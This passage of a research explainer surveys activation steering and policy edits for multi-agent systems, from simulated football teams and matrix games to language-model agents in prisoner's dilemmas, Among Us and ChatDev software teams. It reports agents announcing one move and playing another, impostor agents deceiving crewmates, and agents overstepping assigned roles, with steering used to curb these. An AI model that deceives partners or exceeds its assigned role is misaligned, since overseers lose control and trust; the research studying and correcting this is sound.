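| Completed passes | 6.0 ± 4.6 | 5.6 ± 6.6 | 29.8 ± 16.0 |
| Goal difference | 0.20 ± 0.45 | −0.20 ± 0.84 | −0.40 ± 1.14 |
| KL divergence | | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Individual matches varied widely, but the gain in completed passes is too large for ordinary variation between matches to explain. The random vector changed the policy by about the same amount without increasing completed passes, so the vector's direction matters. A comparison with many random vectors would be stronger evidence, since some that Bush and colleagues tried worked well by chance.

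With the vector, the players attempted five times as many passes but still completed about 47% of them, so failed passes rose from an average of about 7 to 34 per match. Goal difference did not improve, though five matches are too few to detect a change of about one goal per match or less.

This fits what Song and colleagues found when they rewarded passing during training. Their teams passed more, but most of the extra passes were unnecessary and could easily lose the ball. Song and colleagues had more success when they chose a suitable opponent to train against, which is how the offensive passers learned. The vector changed how the pressing team plays, as intended, but there is no evidence that it made the team stronger. Similar vectors also made the team pass more against the other three teams.

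### Where the same method failed

Poupart and colleagues then tried to increase completed passes, possession regains (winning the ball back) and shots in all four teams. They fitted one set of vectors to each team's own matches and another to matches played by whichever team was best at each behaviour. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five matches of self-play.

| Behaviour | Team | No vector | Vector from own matches | Vector from best team's matches |
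|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed passes | Defensive passers | 116.0 ± 28.0 | 133.6 ± 70.3 | |
| | Flank team | 70.2 ± 14.8 | 28.2 ± 14.3 | 53.0 ± 16.3 |
| | Pressing team | 6.0 ± 4.6 | 12.0 ± 10.0 | 7.8 ± 5.3 |
| | Offensive passers | 49.2 ± 21.5 | 64.4 ± 24.3 | 49.0 ± 15.8 |
| Possession regains | Defensive passers | 26.0 ± 2.2 | 25.6 ± 5.1 | 26.6 ± 1.1 |
| | Flank team | 35.6 ± 4.0 | 35.0 ± 8.6 | 31.6 ± 3.7 |
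| | Pressing team | 91.6 ± 13.2 | 86.2 ± 8.7 | |
| | Offensive passers | 40.8 ± 4.4 | 42.6 ± 7.7 | 43.2 ± 6.2 |
| Shots | Defensive passers | 7.2 ± 4.7 | 5.6 ± 4.3 | 13.8 ± 6.0 |
| | Flank team | 9.4 ± 7.2 | 13.4 ± 14.2 | 8.8 ± 7.3 |
| | Pressing team | 10.6 ± 8.6 | 9.4 ± 14.6 | 8.2 ± 5.8 |
| | Offensive passers | 23.6 ± 12.0 | 15.2 ± 7.3 | |

The average rose in 9 of the 21 tests and fell in the other 12. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that only one change was clearly too large to be explained by variation between matches. In that test, the vector was meant to increase the flank team's completed passes, but they fell from 70.2 to 28.2.

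One possible reason is that the flank team already passed often. Pushing every player towards passing in every situation could have led to risky passes that lost the ball, leaving fewer chances to complete passes later. The published results do not include the team's failed passes with this vector, so they don't show whether this happened. Another possible reason is that the gradient predicts an improvement only for small edits, and an edit large enough to change a team's style may be too large for that prediction to hold.

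The pressing team's result also depended heavily on the data. Vectors fitted to its own matches gave 29.8 completed passes in the main experiment but only 12.0 here. In a separate test, vectors fitted to half a match or one match gave about 15 passes, and those from three or five matches gave about 30. A typical match has only six completed passes, so a small sample contains few examples of the behaviour to reward.

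The opponent in the recorded matches may matter even more. A vector fitted to the defensive passers' self-play gave the pressing team only 7.8 completed passes. Another, fitted to the defensive passers' matches against the pressing team, raised its average from 9.0 to 48.2. For this second vector, the researchers weighted each recorded action by

π_pressing(a|o) / π_passing(a|o),

which reduces the influence of actions that the pressing team would rarely take. Without the weighting, the average was still 37.2. Matches against a pressing opponent probably contain situations more like those that the pressing team faces when it plays itself.

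### Crediting one player for a team event

Poupart and colleagues attribute the weak results for possession regains partly to the difficulty of credit assignment, or working out whose actions caused a result. Suppose a defender wins the ball after a teammate blocks a passing route, while eight other players run elsewhere. If the regain counts as a reward for the whole team, the calculation also credits the eight players who had no part in it.

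With enough data, the effects of irrelevant actions should cancel out, but teammates' actions add noise. Suppose one player's choice changes the return by 1, and each of nine teammates' choices independently adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability. This noise has a standard deviation of √9 = 3, so reducing the standard error of the average to 0.1 takes about 900 samples. Kuba, Wen and colleagues proved in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021) that the extra variance caused by learning from a joint estimate of value grows in proportion to the number of agents.

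Credit also has to be divided over time, and the discount factor γ sets how quickly an action's credit shrinks with its distance from the reward. With γ = 0.25, an action two steps before the reward gets one-sixteenth of full credit. In a test, the pressing team completed 7.4 passes without a vector, 29.8 with a vector using γ = 0.25, 8.8 with γ = 0 and 7.2 with γ = 1. A pass takes several steps to arrive, so γ = 0 probably misses the kick, while γ = 1 credits every action for all the passes that follow it in the match. The test used one match of data and its results varied widely, so the best value of γ remains uncertain.

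Possession regains have another problem that better credit assignment would not solve. A team can only win the ball back after losing it. Without a vector, the four teams averaged 26.0, 35.6, 91.6 and 40.8 regains per match, and 26.2, 36.4, 91.4 and 41.2 turnovers. A vector that increased regains would therefore have to increase turnovers by almost as much. Rewarding a quick recovery after each loss would be a better way to encourage pressing.

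Researchers training a team can isolate one agent's contribution in several ways. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes difference rewards, which compare the team's reward with what it would have received without that agent. A related method holds the teammates' actions fixed and compares the agent's action with the average over its alternatives. Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, track which agents can affect one another and credit an agent for a teammate's reward only from the moment its action could have influenced that teammate.

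Poupart and colleagues tried simpler corrections. The network that estimates future reward for the flank team gives higher values to forwards than to centre backs, so a forward's actions can look better just because of the player's position. Subtracting the average for each role removes this bias. On the pressing team, vectors fitted with various averages subtracted gave 25.6 to 27.8 completed passes, compared with 15.2 for a vector fitted without correction. The standard deviations were 14 to 20 passes, too large to tell which correction works best.

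Another test compared a vector shared by all the players with separate vectors for each role or each player. The pressing team completed 2.2 passes without a vector, 17.2 with a shared vector, 26.0 with one for each role and 14.8 with one for each player. Separate vectors can suit different jobs, but each is based on less data, which may explain why one per player did no better than a shared vector.

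## What happens to the group when one agent is edited?

As the two agents meeting in a corridor showed, the value of an edit depends on the other agents. If agent i receives reward rᵢ, its expected return is

Jᵢ(π₁, …, πₙ) = E[Σₜ rᵢ(sₜ, a¹ₜ, …, aⁿₜ)],

where sₜ is the state of the environment and every agent's policy π helps determine the actions a. Editing agent 1 replaces π₁ with π₁′, but the effect on J₁ also depends on how its partners behave:

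- An unresponsive partner has a frozen policy and acts the same way whatever the edited agent does.
- A reactive partner also has a frozen policy, but it observes the edited agent and can change its actions within the episode.
- A learning partner goes on training, so its policy itself changes.

### Two small games

In a stag hunt, two players each choose to hunt stag or hare. Both get 4 if they hunt stag together, a lone stag hunter gets 0, and anyone who hunts hare gets 3. Suppose both agents have learned to hunt hare, and an engineer edits one of them to hunt stag. The edited agent's reward falls from 3 to 0 per round if its partner keeps hunting hare, but both agents' rewards rise from 3 to 4 if the partner also switches to stag.

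In a prisoner's dilemma, each player cooperates or defects. Here, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players have learned to defect, and the engineer edits one to cooperate.

The table gives the returns over ten rounds, with the edited agent's return first. The reactive partner starts with its old move and then copies the edited agent's previous move. The learning partner has finished adapting.

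| Game | No edit | Unresponsive partner | Reactive partner | Learning partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 30, 30 | 0, 30 | 36, 39 | 40, 40 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10, 10 | 0, 50 | 27, 32 | 0, 50 |

With a reactive partner, the edit looks successful in both games. But in the prisoner's dilemma, the edited agent now cooperates whatever happens. If the partner resumes learning, it can raise its own return from 32 to 50 by always defecting. The total change in the edited agent's return has two parts:

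J₁(π₁′, π₂′) − J₁(π₁, π₂) = [J₁(π₁′, π₂) − J₁(π₁, π₂)] + [J₁(π₁′, π₂′) − J₁(π₁′, π₂)],

where π₂′ is the partner's policy after learning. In this case the first bracket is +17 and the second is −27, for a total of −10. An experiment with frozen partners measures only the first bracket.

The strength of the edit also matters, because most edits make an action more or less likely without making it certain. If the edited agent hunts stag with probability p, its partner earns 4p on average from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, so the partner gains by switching to stag only when p is above 0.75. An edit that raises p from 0 to 0.5 halves the edited agent's return against a hare hunter and gives a learning partner no reason to switch. A tight limit on how much the edit can change the policy could therefore do more harm than a looser one.

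In the prisoner's dilemma, no edit to one agent, however strong, makes cooperation the better choice for its partner. If the edited agent cooperates with probability p, the partner earns 3p on average from cooperating and 5p + (1 − p) from defecting. Defecting is therefore better by 1 + p, an advantage that grows as the edited agent cooperates more reliably.

A conditional edit can do better, such as one that makes the agent cooperate in the first round and then copy its partner's previous move. Over ten rounds, a partner that always defects earns 14 and one that always cooperates earns 30. The partner's best policy is to defect only in the last round, which earns 32. A fixed vector may not make the agent copy its partner, but closed-loop editing could, because it can take the partner's last move into account.

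An engineer who controls both agents can edit both, and in the stag hunt each agent then earns 4 from the first round. If the engineer edits one agent and removes the edit after its partner has learned to hunt stag, the agent goes back to hunting hare and the partner earns nothing until it learns again.

### Using edits to find out who relies on whom

Researchers can also use edits to study how a team works. In *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proposed overwriting what an agent represents about its teammates and measuring how much the reward falls. Grupen's doctoral thesis, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), describes the experiments in more detail. Each agent learned separately, and its actions depended only on a concept layer, as in the hard models from the tag game.

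The cooperative tests used Collaborative Cooking, from the Melting Pot collection of multi-agent test environments. Two agents put tomatoes in pots and deliver soup. Grupen trained ten policies and tested each over 100 episodes with each of five random seeds, replacing the concepts about the teammate with fixed values.

One kitchen had ingredients and tools on both sides, so agents could work together or separately. In one trained pair, one agent carried tomatoes to the pot while the other handled dishes and deliveries. Overwriting their concepts about each other made the reward collapse. In another pair, each agent cooked on its own side, and the same edit did no harm. An observer could not have seen this difference from the reward alone, because both approaches can complete the task.

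Grupen then overwrote one concept at a time in the pairs that worked together. Only overwriting the teammate's orientation lowered performance. The fixed orientation might have caused this drop just because it never appeared in training, so Grupen repeated the test with familiar and unfamiliar values and got consistent results. New policies trained without the orientation concept came to depend mainly on whether the teammate was holding soup. A team can thus depend on a single signal, which makes it easy to disrupt with a small edit and may also make it fragile with new partners.

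The test detects reliance on information about teammates, which is narrower than coordination. In another experiment in the thesis, three simulated pursuers that could not observe one another learned to approach an evader from fixed, separate directions. This worked when they were at least as fast as the evader, but failed when their speed was 80% of the evader's or less. Pursuers that could observe one another succeeded at half the evader's speed. The pursuers that could not observe one another had still learned to divide up the work, but overwriting concepts about teammates could not reveal this because they had no such information to overwrite.

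### Idle cooks, flag defenders and a collision

Overwriting an agent's concepts about itself, such as its position, tests whether that agent contributes to the group. In one pair of cooking agents, both contributed, and the edit greatly reduced the reward. In a second pair, only one agent did useful work but both used the same space, and the reward fell only slightly. In a third, one agent never moved, and editing it did not change the reward.

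This test works best when the partner cannot make up for the damage. Suppose two cooks can do each other's jobs. If the edit stops one from working and the other takes over, the reward may hardly change, and the edited cook will look as if it had been idle before the edit, even if it had been productive. Comparing the partner's actions with and without the edit would show whether the partner had taken over.

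In Capture the Flag, Grupen used the same edits during training to identify each agent's role. The red team was losing at episode 45 but had found a dominant strategy by episode 55. One red agent did worse when Grupen overwrote its concepts about itself, the blue attacker or its own team's flag, which suggests that it was defending. The other depended on its concepts about both flags and all the other agents, as an attacker would. Watching the agents play confirmed these roles.

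The clearest example of harm spreading from an edited agent comes from Clean Up, where agents harvest fruit that grows only if someone cleans a river. When Grupen edited the agents, the rewards of Agents 1 and 2 changed together, and the two agents stood idle for longer and ended up closer to each other. These changes suggest that they had been coordinating.

To investigate, Grupen recorded how overwriting each concept in each agent affected every agent's average reward. For each edit, a regression then found a small set of other edits with similar effects:

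min over β of ‖x − Xβ‖² + α‖β‖₁,

where x holds the effects of one edit, X holds the effects of all the others and a larger α leaves fewer non-zero entries in β. Those non-zero entries link edits whose effects are alike.

The regression found no link between Agent 1's concepts about Agent 2 and Agent 2's concepts about Agent 1. It did strongly link Agent 1's concept of the nearest pollution to its concept of Agent 4's orientation. Agent 4 often went to clean the river, and Agent 1 used these two cues to decide when to run over and eat the fruit in the area Agent 4 had left. Overwriting either cue sent Agent 1 into Agent 2's path, and the collisions harmed Agent 2 even though it did not depend on Agent 1.

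Similar effects do not prove that one agent depends on another. Two concepts can be linked just because the same agent needs both for the same job. The recorded movements explain the collision, and the regression helps identify which movements to examine.

### What happened when researchers removed social activity

Two studies compared mice with artificial agents and edited the agents, which were ordinary recurrent networks with memory but no named concepts. In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026; online 2025), pairs of mice earned water by poking their noses into ports within 0.75 seconds of each other. Silencing the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region, made them worse at this, but the experiment did not distinguish the roles of different kinds of neurons there.

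Two artificial agents moved on separate halves of an eight-by-eight grid. They had to reach their own "nose-poke" locations within two steps of each other and then go to their water. They gained 4 points for each success, and lost 0.5 for a poke without the partner and 0.1 for most other steps. The locations changed after each success, so the agents could not rely on a memorised route. Each agent observed both agents' positions and had a network of 256 units.

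Jiang and colleagues looked for two kinds of unit in ten trained pairs of agents. "Hold" units were most active when an agent was near its poke location but its partner was far away. "Proceed" units were most active when both were near. The researchers zeroed up to 40 units of one kind in both agents and ran ten episodes of 200 steps.

| Units removed | Total pokes | Successful trials | Missed trials |
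|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Fell by 73% | Fell | No increase |
| Hold | Little change | Fell | Rose |
| Random | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Without hold units, the agents poked roughly as often as before, but less often together. Without proceed units, they mostly stopped poking. A network might be more sensitive to losing very active units, so Jiang and colleagues also removed enough randomly chosen units to match the variance of the hold and proceed units. This still had little effect.

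These are strong controls for a claim about which units the policies depend on, but they don't show that increasing the activity of hold units would make an impatient agent wait. The researchers also edited both agents in each pair, so the results cannot show how well an intact agent would cope with an edited partner. One impatient agent is enough to cause a miss, but a reactive partner might sometimes hurry to catch up.

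The other study edited only one agent. In *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (2025), Zhang, Phi and colleagues trained an "explorer" to visit new tiles on a grid and a "chaser" to block it by colliding with it. Each agent had its own 256-unit network and a limited field of view.

Zhang and colleagues searched for directions in the two agents' activations that varied together. In outline, let each row of X hold the chaser's activation at one step and each row of Y the explorer's, with averages subtracted. Up to a constant, their cross-covariance is

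C = XᵀY = USVᵀ.

The columns of U are directions in the chaser's network, and those of V are the matching directions in the explorer's. S ranks the pairs by how strongly they vary together. The researchers removed the top ten from the chaser before its network computed an action:

h′ = h − U₁₀U₁₀ᵀh.

Applying the ablation edit from the first section to ten directions at once made the chaser collide with the explorer less often, keep it in view less of the time and stay farther away on average. Removing a similar amount of variance at random caused no significant loss of social behaviour.

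Zhang and colleagues also trained agents with no reward for collisions and no view of each other. These agents had almost no shared directions, even when the researchers later gave them the same view as the social agents. The shared activity therefore came from learning to interact, since similar inputs alone were not enough to produce it.

It is less clear whether similarity between the two networks matters in itself. The top shared direction also held more information about the partner's behaviour than the rest of the activation. Removing such directions might make the chaser worse only because it can no longer track the explorer, whether or not the explorer's network is similar. A useful comparison would be to remove ten directions that predict the explorer's position but correlate only weakly with the explorer's activations.

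Both studies, like Grupen's tests, removed or replaced information, which mostly made social behaviour worse. Improving a team through one member is harder, although correcting the lost child's belief about its location helped its parent find it. None of these studies reports training the partners to adapt to an edited agent, so they leave the prisoner's dilemma problem untested.

### Guiding a team through one agent

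In *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied whether giving one agent an extra goal can guide a whole team. In their example, nobody can instruct every self-driving car at a busy junction, but telling one car to yield might let the others organise themselves around it. Their method does not edit activations, but it helps explain when intervening on one agent could be enough.

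They represent a task as a diagram of the agents' decisions, the information available to them and their rewards. From this they derive a relevance graph, which has an arrow from one decision to another if finding the best policy for the second requires knowing the policy for the first. In the corridor example from the first section, each agent's best side depends on the side the other chooses, so there are arrows in both directions. Agents that learn separately may then settle on policies that don't match. One solution is to train them together.

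Guiding one agent is another. If a signal leads one agent to keep left, the other can learn to keep left in response, and the graph no longer has a loop. Liu and colleagues implement this with a "pre-policy", an added module that receives the chosen agent's information and a guidance signal. Its output becomes an extra input to that agent's decision. Training aims to maximise

U_total = U_task + U_extra,

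where U_task is the reward for the team's task and U_extra rewards the additional outcome that the designer wants. The researchers tested this in simple particle simulations and in Hanabi, a cooperative card game where players can see everyone's cards except their own. They report that guiding one agent was effective.

The method is designed to choose between equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Liu and colleagues consider cases where several equilibria do equally well on the task and the designer prefers one of them. The corridor is one such case, since passing on the left is as good as passing on the right.

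The stag hunt also has two equilibria, but hunting hare together gives both agents a lower reward than hunting stag together. Guiding one agent can still get both to hunt stag if the partner keeps learning and the guided agent hunts stag often enough. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Making one agent cooperate cannot make mutual cooperation stable, because the partner always gets a higher reward by defecting. The designer would have to change the rewards, or have the agents play repeatedly and make the edited agent cooperate only if its partner has cooperated.

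The relevance graph also suggests which agent to edit. A good target is one whose policy affects what is best for the others. In a trained team, Grupen's method can help find one by overwriting the other agents' concepts about each candidate and measuring which overwrite harms performance most. In Clean Up, that would favour Agent 4, whose movements Agent 1 depended on. The cook that never moved would be a poor choice unless the edit could first get it to do something its partner would respond to.

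## Do such interventions work on language-model agents that play or work together?

Researchers have changed how language models play games and divide work by editing their activations. This is only indirect evidence about agents that learned together, because most of these models were never trained together. Developers train a language model to predict the next word of a text, then usually tune it by itself to follow instructions. When two such models play a game, each receives the rules and past moves as text and writes its next move. Any cooperation between them draws on what they learned from text, including a lot about famous games.

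One study came closer to multi-agent reinforcement learning but did not edit activations. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a large model by reinforcement learning to play Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation and conquest. They ran transcripts of its games through a different model and used that model's sparse autoencoder to find behaviours that changed during training. They then described ten behaviours, such as coalition building, in the prompt of a model without the Diplomacy training. Over ten games with each prompt, this model scored an average of 43.7 with the descriptions and 38.2 with the ordinary prompt. The published p-value of 0.006 is consistent with 20 games per prompt, but the same averages and standard deviations give about 0.05 for ten.

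No published study appears to have steered the activations of a language model trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning.

### Steering personality in the prisoner's dilemma

In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) studied language models playing a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player serves one year in prison if both cooperate and three if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the cooperator serves five years. Without steering, median cooperation rates ranged from 0.10 for Gemma2-9b to 0.70 for Llama-3.1-8b.

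The researchers steered a third model, Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion weights. They compared its activations on prompts that rated its personality "100%" or "0%" on a trait such as agreeableness, and took the main direction of difference at each layer as a steering vector. They added these vectors to the activations in the middle layers at every token (a word or piece of a word) the model generated.

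The opponents in the first experiment followed simple rules: always cooperate, always defect, or choose at random. In a second experiment, the players announced their moves before choosing, and the opponent's rule was either altruistic or selfish. The table gives median rates.

| Behaviour | Opponent | No steering | More agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates despite defection | Always defects | 0.00 | 0.44 |
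| Cooperates after the opponent returns to cooperating | Random | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Defects in response to defection | Random | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Announces one move and plays the other | Altruistic | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Announces one move and plays the other | Selfish | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The agreeable model's median rate of defection was zero against the opponent that always cooperated. But each time the model cooperates with an opponent that always defects, it serves two extra years. Cooperating at a rate of 0.44 therefore adds about nine years to the 30 that it would serve over ten rounds by always defecting.

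In a third experiment, both players were steered copies of the model. Two agreeable players served 60% fewer years in total than two unsteered ones. The largest possible reduction is 67%, from six years a round to two, so the agreeable pair must have cooperated in most rounds. But when partners had different traits, the agreeable and conscientious players tended to serve more time than their partners. A partner that kept learning could exploit them further, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma example.

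These results come from one model, one steering strength and one set of payoffs. Steering towards conscientiousness or openness also reduced median defection to zero against the opponent that always cooperated, so this effect was not specific to agreeableness.

Making some agents more honest can change the outcome of a game by making those agents worse at their assigned task. In Among Us, two impostors try to deceive the other players, called crewmates. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes steering only the impostors towards honesty, using Llama-3.3-70B. The crewmates' win rate rose from about 49% to 95% with one steering method and to 80% with another. Both methods had preserved the model's abilities in other tests, so a general loss of ability is a less likely explanation.

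A single uncooperative model can also change its partner's behaviour. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) paired four unsteered models in 50-round prisoner's dilemmas, with ten runs per pairing. The three larger models always cooperated with one another when asked for a move without written reasoning. Paired with Llama-3-8B, which nearly always defected, each of them soon defected too. An edit that makes one agent defect might therefore make its partner defect as well, but the researchers tested steering only on single decisions, not in games against a live partner.

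### Learning a vector from play

Contrasting prompts show how a model represents a description such as "agreeable", but that representation may differ from what helps the model play well. In *Steering LLMs for Multi-agent Decision-making using Representation Learning*, Huh and Mohapatra instead learn steering representations from interaction trajectories, which are records of what agents did during a game.

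Their method uses latent variables, which are inferred during training rather than supplied as labels, to represent the interaction. It ties these variables to how the game develops and encourages them to stay consistent over time. In principle, trajectories can show how one player's move affects another's next move, which a pair of personality prompts cannot. The method might also help where contrastive steering fails, as at the fork in the grid, if the learned variables capture the effects of different actions.

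Huh and Mohapatra tested several families of open models on γ-Bench, a collection of cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive games. Their abstract reports consistent improvements in social and strategic performance but gives neither the size of the improvements nor the baselines, so it is hard to judge from the abstract whether learning from play works better than contrasting prompts.

### Keeping agents in their assigned roles

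Language-model agents can also work as a team. ChatDev and MetaGPT organise them as a small software company, with roles such as chief executive, programmer and code reviewer. An agent oversteps its role when it does another agent's job, for example when a reviewer rewrites the code instead of commenting on it.

In October 2026, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Own Role*, introduced a form of closed-loop editing to prevent this. It has three steps:

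1. Run the model on the same tasks with and without a role's instructions. The average difference between the activations at one layer is the role's steering vector, v.
2. Train a linear probe on activations from replies that stayed within the role and replies that overstepped it. The probe outputs p, its estimate of the probability of overstepping.
3. As the agent writes, recompute p at every token and replace the activation h with

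h′ = h + αpv,

where α sets the maximum strength. With the researchers' setting of α = 1.2 for the model Qwen2.5-7B, a probability of 0.1 adds 0.12v and a probability of 0.9 adds 1.08v. In one example, the probe's estimate began to rise before the reviewer started rewriting code, so the edit could act before the mistake appeared.

All the agents in a team ran on the same model, but each steered role had its own vector and probe, so the researchers could correct the reviewer without affecting the programmer. In ChatDev, they steered only the chief executive, chief product officer and reviewer, because the other roles rarely overstepped.

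The table gives results for ChatDev with Qwen2.5-7B on 1,200 software tasks. In the regeneration method, GPT-4o checked each reply, and the agent rewrote any that went beyond its role. Fine-tuning trained a small set of added weights on replies that stayed within the role.

| Method | Tasks with overstepping | Quality | Time per task (seconds) | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original role instructions | 42.7% | 0.755 | 341 | 37,700 |
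| Added examples in the prompt | 25.9% | 0.813 | 294 | 31,900 |
| Regeneration | 15.3% | 0.811 | 461 | 51,300 |
| Fine-tuning | 11.5% | 0.830 | 228 | 26,100 |
| Steering at fixed strength | 5.9% | 0.821 | 207 | 22,800 |
| Steering scaled by the probe | 7.8% | 0.838 | 211 | 24,300 |

Fixed steering prevented the most overstepping but sometimes damaged replies that were already fine, even making them meaningless. Scaling the edit reduced this damage. Across both team systems and two models, scaled steering raised quality by 10–11%, made teams 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast and cut token use by 27–39%.

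Quality here is the average of three measures: the share of programs with no unfinished placeholders, the share that run, and the similarity between the code and the written request. In the tests in the table, the share of programs that ran rose from 87% to 96%. But a program can run without doing what the customer asked, and textual similarity is a weak check of whether it does.

GPT-4o also judged overstepping in the final results. Its labels matched human labels in 96–100% of the replies checked for each role, so judging errors are unlikely to explain the large reduction in overstepping. Steering's advantage over fine-tuning was much smaller, with quality scores of 0.838 and 0.830, but fine-tuning needed 8.7 times as much computation to prepare each role.

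### Is steering better than prompting?

Unlike the football and quadrotor policies, a language model can receive instructions in words, so steering needs to offer something that a good prompt does not. In the software teams, steering worked better than adding examples to the prompt, but it supplemented the role instructions rather than replacing them.

Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, made a direct comparison using Llama-3.3-70B. One of their four tasks was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 tokens and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. The model played the second player, responding to offers written into the prompt rather than to a live partner.

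Across the four tasks, steering with probes or sparse autoencoders worked better than assigning the model a personality in the prompt. The advantage narrowed when the prompt included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. In work outside games, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) note in *Steer Like the LLM* that activation steering often does worse than prompting. They found that a prompt affects some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, a pattern that common steering methods do not reproduce. Their method, which adjusts the steering strength for each token, compared favourably with prompting on two sets of tests.

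Sometimes neither approach works. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe on the activations near the end of a model's reasoning predicted how strongly the model favoured particular actions, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Yet adding a direction associated with a chosen action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. An explicit instruction to disregard misleading reasoning produced the intended action in 1.0%. Skipping part of one layer changed the action in up to 29.2% of cases, so it was possible to change the model's choice but hard to make it choose a particular action. Cao's corridor agents showed the same gap between reading internal representations and using them to control behaviour.

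### Does a cooperative move show a cooperative motive?

Adding a vector labelled "altruism" may make a model give more money without increasing the weight it places on its partner's welfare. The vector could instead change the model's tone, its preference for certain words, how readily it adopts a suggested character or how it interprets the game.

*Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026), a study of Qwen2.5-7B, gives the clearest example of steering that affects a model's tone and choices differently. An altruism vector raised the model's average gift from $15 to as much as $55 when it could give away any part of $100. With a forgiveness vector, the model gave answers that another language model rated as more forgiving, but its choices became less forgiving in a game about trusting a partner who had previously betrayed it. It wrote about rebuilding confidence but sent only about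 $30, so its explanations alone would have given the wrong idea of the vector's effect.

The effect of an intervention can also depend on the names of the moves. Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, gave Gemma-2B a prisoner's dilemma in which "green" meant cooperate and "blue" meant defect. Adding a sparse-autoencoder feature associated with sacrifice gave an average defection probability of 22%, while subtracting it gave 69%. Features for the words "green" and "blue" also had large effects, so the sacrifice result may not reflect a change in values. A feature for trust had almost no effect, with 47% defection when added and 50% when subtracted. Chojnacki tested 2,339 features, so some with suitable meanings could have had large effects by coincidence.

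Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found a direction in Llama-3-8B that gave them fine control over cooperation. They set the activation's component along a unit vector v to a chosen value c:

h′ = h + (c − v·h)v.

On 50 prompts where the model chose between the two moves, its probability of cooperating rose steadily from 0% to 92.5% as c increased. In a stag hunt, however, adding the same vector made the model more likely to hunt hare. With the payoffs used earlier, hunting hare never helps the partner and can reduce the partner's score by 4 points, so the vector evidently does something other than increase a general wish to help.

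The wording of the game had a large effect on the unsteered models as well. When the researchers replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square", the three larger models' cooperation fell from 100% to between 36% and 52%, although the game was still a prisoner's dilemma. A steering test with these neutral names would show how much the vector depends on the original words.

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for a broader social effect. The paper identifies sparse-autoencoder features that distinguished generous from selfish choices in Llama-3.1-8B. Features linked to strategy, such as splitting equally or giving the minimum, strongly affected how much the model gave. Features linked to positive or negative emotion had little effect, which suggests that the change in giving was not just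 a change of tone.

The researchers combined features from the giving game into one vector and tried it in other games. In a trust game, the model invested an average of 16.4% of its money without the vector, 43.2% with the vector added, and 2.8% with it subtracted. The vector hardly changed the model's answers to three numerical puzzles with no social content, so it did not simply raise every number.

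But in the ultimatum game, adding the vector also raised the smallest offer the model would accept. A player who cared only about increasing the other player's payoff would accept any offer, since rejecting it leaves the other player with nothing. A preference for equal shares explains this result better than generosity does, and it also fits the larger gifts and investments.

In games where the partner can respond, a change in behaviour may also come from a change in what the model expects its partner to do. Sun and Zhang built separate vectors for how altruistic the model is and how altruistic it expects others to be. The expectation vectors had more effect on its predictions about other players, which suggests that the model represents the two partly separately. A model might therefore invest more in a trust game because it expects a larger return, without having become any kinder. Having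 it give money to a player who cannot respond removes that reason, and renaming the moves tests whether it prefers particular words. A claim that the model's motives changed should rest on both checks, along with games where generosity and equal sharing lead to different choices.

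## Do interventions transfer to new tasks, opponents and agents?

An intervention transfers if it still works in a setting other than the one it was fitted in. For example, Zhang, Wang and colleagues' altruism vector partly transferred from a giving game to a trust game. For agents trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning, researchers have tested fitted vectors against new opponents, but there appear to be no published tests with new teammates, in a different game or in another network.

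### What changes and what carries over

A setting can change in several ways. The agent may encounter new states of the same task, such as a match with a different random start. It may face a new layout, new opponents or new teammates, control a physical robot instead of a simulated one, or do a different task. Researchers may also try the intervention on another network, perhaps one trained for the same task.

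An engineer can reuse a fitted vector without new data, or reuse only the method, which requires recording new episodes and fitting a new vector. Success with the second approach shows that the method is general, but not that a fitted vector transfers. For example, Poupart and colleagues steered three chess models that imitate players of different skill by fitting new vectors for each one.

A fair measure of transfer compares the two. Let Δ_B(v) be the change that vector v produces in a new setting B, and let v_A and v_B be vectors fitted in the old and new settings. Then

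T = Δ_B(v_A) / Δ_B(v_B).

If the old vector adds 10 passes per match and a newly fitted one adds 20, T is 0.5. If neither vector has any effect, the method itself fails in the new setting, and the old vector's failure is little evidence about transfer.

The right strength can change too. The formula α = √(2ε/vᵀFv) uses the Fisher matrix F, the policy's sensitivity to edits averaged over the states used for fitting. If F_A and F_B are the matrices for the two settings, the policy change in the new one is roughly

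½α² vᵀF_B v = ε · (vᵀF_B v)/(vᵀF_A v).

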